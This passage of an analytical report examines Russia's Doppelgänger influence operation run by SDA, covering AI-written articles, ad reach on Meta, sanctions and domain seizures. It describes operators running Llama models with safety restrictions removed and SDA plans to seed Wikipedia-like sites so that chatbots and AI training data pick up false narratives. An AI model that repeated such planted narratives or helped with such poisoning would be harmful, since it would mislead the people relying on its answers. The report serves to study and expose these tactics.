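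That is only weak evidence against Insikt Group's claim. OpenAI can see only the use of its own models, and the people behind Election Watch may have used another company's model or accounts that OpenAI had not linked to the operation. OpenAI's findings make AI use at Election Watch more plausible, because they show that people in the same operation used these tools a few months later.

### The comparison with CopyCop

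Sometimes the published text alone proves AI use. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a separate Russian network whose operators used language models to rewrite articles from real news outlets. They published so many articles, over 19,000 by March 2024, that they sometimes mistakenly pasted in parts of their instructions to the model or its replies. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same instruction to rewrite the article from a conservative standpoint and criticise the French government. Other articles contained phrases such as "an AI language model".

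An instruction to a chatbot in a news article is stronger evidence of AI writing than a word such as "moreover", because it has hardly any innocent explanation. Insikt Group reported nothing like it on Election Watch. The CopyCop instructions also show how easily operators can get a model to take sides, which weakens the argument that Election Watch's neutral tone is a sign of AI writing.

In 2024, Insikt Group thought CopyCop's operators were very likely using OpenAI's models. By September 2025, it had found evidence that they were running models themselves. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), they probably used two versions of Meta's Llama 3, which anyone can download, with the safety restrictions removed. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the computers. The network set up more than 300 websites that year.

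Running their own models protects the operators from the kind of investigation that exposed Doppelgänger's accounts at OpenAI, because no AI company can see their requests, refuse them or ban the operators.

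## Audience, takedowns and sanctions

Insikt Group found no significant engagement by real users with any of the articles in the Ukrainian campaign. The 800 accounts posted constantly, but Recorded Future described their views, likes, shares and replies as negligible. In the German campaign, at least 60 accounts promoted a single Grenzezank article but got few views for their number and no notable response.

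For the American campaign, the analysts could not tell how many people the 74 Warfare Insider posts had reached, because the platform had suspended all the accounts behind them.

### What the numbers measure

X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if that person scrolls past it. Likes and shares take more effort, but operators can fake them, as OpenAI suspected they had done on X. But someone can also read a fake Spiegel article to the end and believe it without leaving any trace on X.

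Low view counts and engagement show that few people saw the links or reacted to them publicly, but they don't measure what readers thought afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the material with similar people who had not, which Insikt Group did not attempt.

The operators' own tracking servers give a better idea of how many people opened the articles. BayLfV counted 828,842 clicks in the 250 days from 1 November 2023, or about 3,300 a day across all the target countries. Keitaro had automatically deleted the older click data. The total works out to about 104 clicks for each of the 7,983 entries in the tracking system, though the true average is somewhat higher because the operators created some entries before the click data begin. Even the most popular articles lost their audience within 24 hours, so the operators had to keep producing new ones.

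The total overstates the audience for the false articles because it includes clicks on links to genuine articles and the operators' own test clicks. BayLfV writes that the operation reached more than three quarters of a million users, but it counted clicks, and one person can click many times. However, the two servers handled only part of the operation's traffic, so other readers are missing from the count.

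The short version of BayLfV's *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne* shows that clicks peaked at just under 160,000 a month in January 2024. Clicks from Facebook then collapsed, while those from X fell in February and then held roughly steady. BayLfV does not explain the collapse. Meta may have blocked more of the links, or the operators may have moved their Facebook traffic to other servers. The advertising data suggest that Meta had not solved the problem.

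### Advertising on Facebook

The largest audience figures come from paid advertising. EU law requires Meta to keep a public library of the ads it shows in the EU, so outsiders can search for the operation's ads and see how many accounts each one reached.

*No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024) used software to find ads that were copies, translations or rewordings of each other. It identified 3,826 pro-Russian ads that ran in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024, with a combined reach of over 38 million accounts. Someone who saw ten of the ads counts ten times in that total. The average daily reach was about 139,000 accounts in France and 37,000 in Germany.

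Meta said in 2023 that the operation had little impact on its platform. Bouchaud and colleagues found activity five to ten times larger than earlier researchers had seen, with no sign of a decline. Meta moderated less than 20% of the ads. In September 2023, for example, the operators ran 11 ads in France after the United States announced a new aid package for Ukraine. The ads reached 132,261 accounts in two days, and Meta labeled none of the ads as political.

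That label matters because Meta requires political advertisers to verify their identity and show who paid. But Meta relies on advertisers to declare that their ads are political, and the operators didn't declare theirs. CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads* reports that Meta approved at least 275 more pro-Russian ads between 1 and 27 May 2024, just before the European Parliament elections. They reached just over three million accounts, nearly half in Italy.

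Far fewer people clicked on the ads. In 2024 an anonymous source leaked thousands of SDA's internal files to the Estonian outlet Delfi and Süddeutsche Zeitung. The files included 480 screenshots of Facebook's advertising dashboard, which showed prices and click rates that the public ad library omits. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) used this data to estimate that more than 8,000 ads drew about 123,000 clicks in the EU after the EU had sanctioned SDA, and earned Meta at least $338,000.

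Even if all those clicks had come from the 3,826 French and German ads, the ads would have drawn only about one click for every 300 accounts reached. Some people who didn't click may still have absorbed the message, since an ad's picture and caption can make a political point on their own.

The leak also strengthened the case against SDA. Bouchaud and colleagues matched 76 cartoons from the company's files to 360 ads on Meta's platforms. Most of the cartoons appeared in an ad within a week of their creation, three of them on the same day. These matches are much more direct evidence of who did the work than a shared server address.

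### The warning of long-term harm

Recorded Future found almost no engagement but warned that Doppelgänger could, in the long term, erode public trust, increase polarisation and manipulate public policy. The analysts based this warning on the fact that the operators kept adapting after each exposure and seemed to be trying to change opinion gradually. They offered no polling or audience research, and no example of a policy the operation had affected.

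The operation's persistence is weak evidence of harm. It shows that somebody keeps paying for the work, but the client may be badly informed about the results. The only public reaction the analysts described is evidence against harm. Bystanders and independent researchers occasionally questioned in public whether the sites were genuine, which the analysts saw as a likely success for media literacy.

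The leaked files suggest why poor results might not stop the work. SDA's staff judged how well Doppelgänger was doing by following press coverage of it and reports by Meta and outside researchers, so the company could present its own exposure as an achievement.

The warning could still be right, because none of these measurements would reveal a small shift in opinion that built up over several years. But in 2023 it was a hypothesis about the future, supported by much less evidence than the finding of negligible engagement.

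### Suspensions, sanctions and seizures

The platform suspended nearly all the accounts that had promoted the Election Watch article in November 2023. Instagram accounts for Election Watch and Haüyne Scherben also disappeared, as did MyPride's posts there. Insikt Group inferred from their absence that Meta had probably removed them.

Suspensions do little lasting damage to an operation like this one, because the accounts it had to replace were only weeks old and had almost no followers. A year later, CeMAS judged that X was still not acting consistently enough. The operation's posts remained available even though researchers had reported its campaigns to X and regulators had opened proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act.

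The EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023, followed by the United States in March 2024 and the United Kingdom in October 2024. The operators still bought advertising from Meta by using false names, although the sanctions should have made this difficult. Bouchaud and colleagues found that Meta had approved ads whose declared beneficiary was "Fake", a single full stop or a random string of letters. They argue that Meta's approval of the ads raises serious legal questions. The leaked files do not show how the payments got around the sanctions.

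The sanctions did help the US government act against the websites. In September 2024 it announced that it was seizing 32 domains, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*. Using US-based domain names for the benefit of sanctioned people and companies was illegal, so the payments for them counted as money laundering. The clones also infringed the newspapers' registered trademarks. At the same time, the US Treasury sanctioned ten more individuals and two entities over Russian efforts to influence the 2024 presidential election.

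The announcement also says that the operators used AI tools to create some of their paid social media ads. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that they had promoted "AI-generated false narratives". The announcement does not say which articles AI wrote or how investigators knew. It supports the general claim that the operation used AI, but it does not mention Election Watch and so adds no evidence about that site.

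### What survived

The operators recovered quickly. Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025) reports that SDA typically tried to restore its operations within hours or days of a takedown or seizure. (It also calls the American action an indictment of SDA's operators, but the Justice Department announced a seizure of domains, not criminal charges.)

Insikt Group began finding new domains in October 2024, the month after the seizures. By February 2025 it had found at least eight new websites, under seven new brands, aimed at voters in Germany's federal election that month. As in 2023, each brand had its own theme. Kriminal Radar ("crime radar") stirred up fear of migrants, Tageswirtschaft ("daily economy") covered the German economy, and Östlicher Wind ("easterly wind") addressed readers in eastern Germany. The operators also kept running clones of Der Spiegel and Welt.

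The countermeasures still hindered the operators, who had abandoned several of their older brands, probably because researchers and governments kept exposing and disrupting them. Insikt Group thought the operators wanted a longer-lasting network, but an outlet they must replace every year or so has little time to win regular readers.

The new brands attracted few views or interactions. Insikt Group judged that Russian influence operations as a whole had "very likely" not meaningfully changed German voters' behaviour by mid-February. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025), published the same month, shows that the operators had not reduced their output despite low engagement. Doppelgänger and Operation Undercut, a related SDA operation, were using nine languages and four platforms, with thousands of accounts on X alone.

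In October 2026 the operators launched another campaign on X, targeting the US midterm elections, Israel's election on 27 October and France's 2027 presidential race, according to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026). More than 50 accounts, most with women's names, posed as Israelis or French voters and posted once each between 7 and 9 October. Over 1,000 other accounts then quoted these posts in replies to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The replies contained no text of their own, so a keyword search would not find them.

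Alethea, a company that investigates online influence operations, estimated that the accounts produced at least 150,000 of these quote-posts. X suspended many of the accounts within days, and by 10 October only about 38,000 of the quote-posts, roughly a quarter, were still visible. Each reply received very few views, and the original posts drew little genuine engagement.

The links passed through four stages: the posted address, a page that screened visitors, a redirect server and the fake article. The 2023 chain also had four parts if the tracking server and the article are counted. The final sites were clones of the Israeli news site Walla! and the French publications Le Parisien and Le Point, all of which the operation had imitated before. The operators had registered all three domains within two hours in May 2025 and kept them in reserve for 17 months.

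The message to Americans had changed, however. In 2024 the network's fake accounts posed as conservative voters who opposed aid to Ukraine, while the 2026 accounts posed as Israelis who felt betrayed by America, especially by the Democrats. One wave of posts used an AI-generated picture of a donkey, the Democratic Party's symbol, tearing an Israeli flag.

### Search engines and chatbots

Search engines had generally not listed the earlier clones, but Google had indexed the new articles. Alethea warned that chatbots, especially Grok, might therefore cite them when people asked about the elections.

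Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, describe 73 leaked SDA files that Bloomberg News reviewed, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Under the name Project 2026, SDA planners proposed a network of reference sites resembling Wikipedia, along with media outlets and fake think tanks, to influence search results and the answers of AI chatbots.

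The operation's articles could reach readers through AI chatbots in two ways. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and summarise the pages they find, and AI companies train their models on large amounts of text from the web. Either way, the operators would not need fake social media accounts, which platforms can suspend, or have to persuade anyone to click on a link. A reader might see only the chatbot's answer and never notice the source's suspicious web address.

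A document about Germany, dated 15 January 2026, put the number of web pages already created at 200,000. It set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. SDA cannot directly retrain another company's model, so "train" probably means publishing text where chatbots or the companies' data collectors will find it. The figure of 200,000 is hard to check because the document does not name the websites, and SDA had a reason to impress whoever was paying for the project.

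There is much less evidence of results. One proposal, dated 14 April, was for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian narratives inserted into its most-read pages. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, but they were created in January, so they cannot have resulted from the proposal in its April form. Their hosting company has since suspended them. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom Russian operators had targeted with false stories, decisively won the election on 7 June.

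The Armenian sites show that somebody had begun to build what the planners described, but not that a chatbot ever used it. The plans and Alethea's warning make that a plausible risk, but to demonstrate it, a researcher would need a chatbot answer that cited one of the sites or repeated a false claim that had appeared only there.

### Stories that reached American politicians

Although the evidence points to a tiny audience, The Insider's investigation describes a team of hundreds. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) draws on hacked correspondence between SDA and the Russian Presidential Administration. The team includes Foreign Ministry staff who write false stories in several languages and designers who make deepfakes. Other staff use AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country and to make the disinformation more politically effective.

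BayLfV had already concluded that the operators probably used language models to analyse press coverage, because they reacted so quickly to the news. Both accounts concern planning and research, not the writing of articles.

Lyndell's main example of success is a false story about "Zelensky's yacht". The Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda published it in late 2023, and it also appeared in English on DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine who lives in Russia. That December, JD Vance, then a senator, asked on Steve Bannon's podcast whether Americans should lose Social Security benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. Lyndell also names Senator Thom Tillis and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene among the politicians who brought up the story.

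SDA's staff collected the reposts for the Presidential Administration in a folder whose title presented them as coverage of the "Doppelgänger group" and its work. The folder is good evidence that SDA wanted credit for the story, but weaker evidence that SDA invented it, because the company had an interest in showing its client a success. In 2025 Recorded Future thought that operations like Doppelgänger very likely relied on engagement figures to justify their government contracts.

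Lyndell also uses "Doppelgänger" more broadly than Insikt Group did in its report, applying it to the whole team around SDA and the Presidential Administration. Recorded Future assigns DC Weekly to the separate CopyCop network. The yacht story spread through a Russian newspaper and DC Weekly, without the cloned newspapers and chains of redirects that Insikt Group described in 2023, so it doesn't show how many people the network in that report reached.

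A fake video about the US aid agency USAID received millions of views in early 2025, but the same caution applies because Recorded Future attributes it to Operation Overload, another separate Russian operation. Both cases show that Russian disinformation can reach a large audience, but Lyndell judges that the team has had "more failures than successes".
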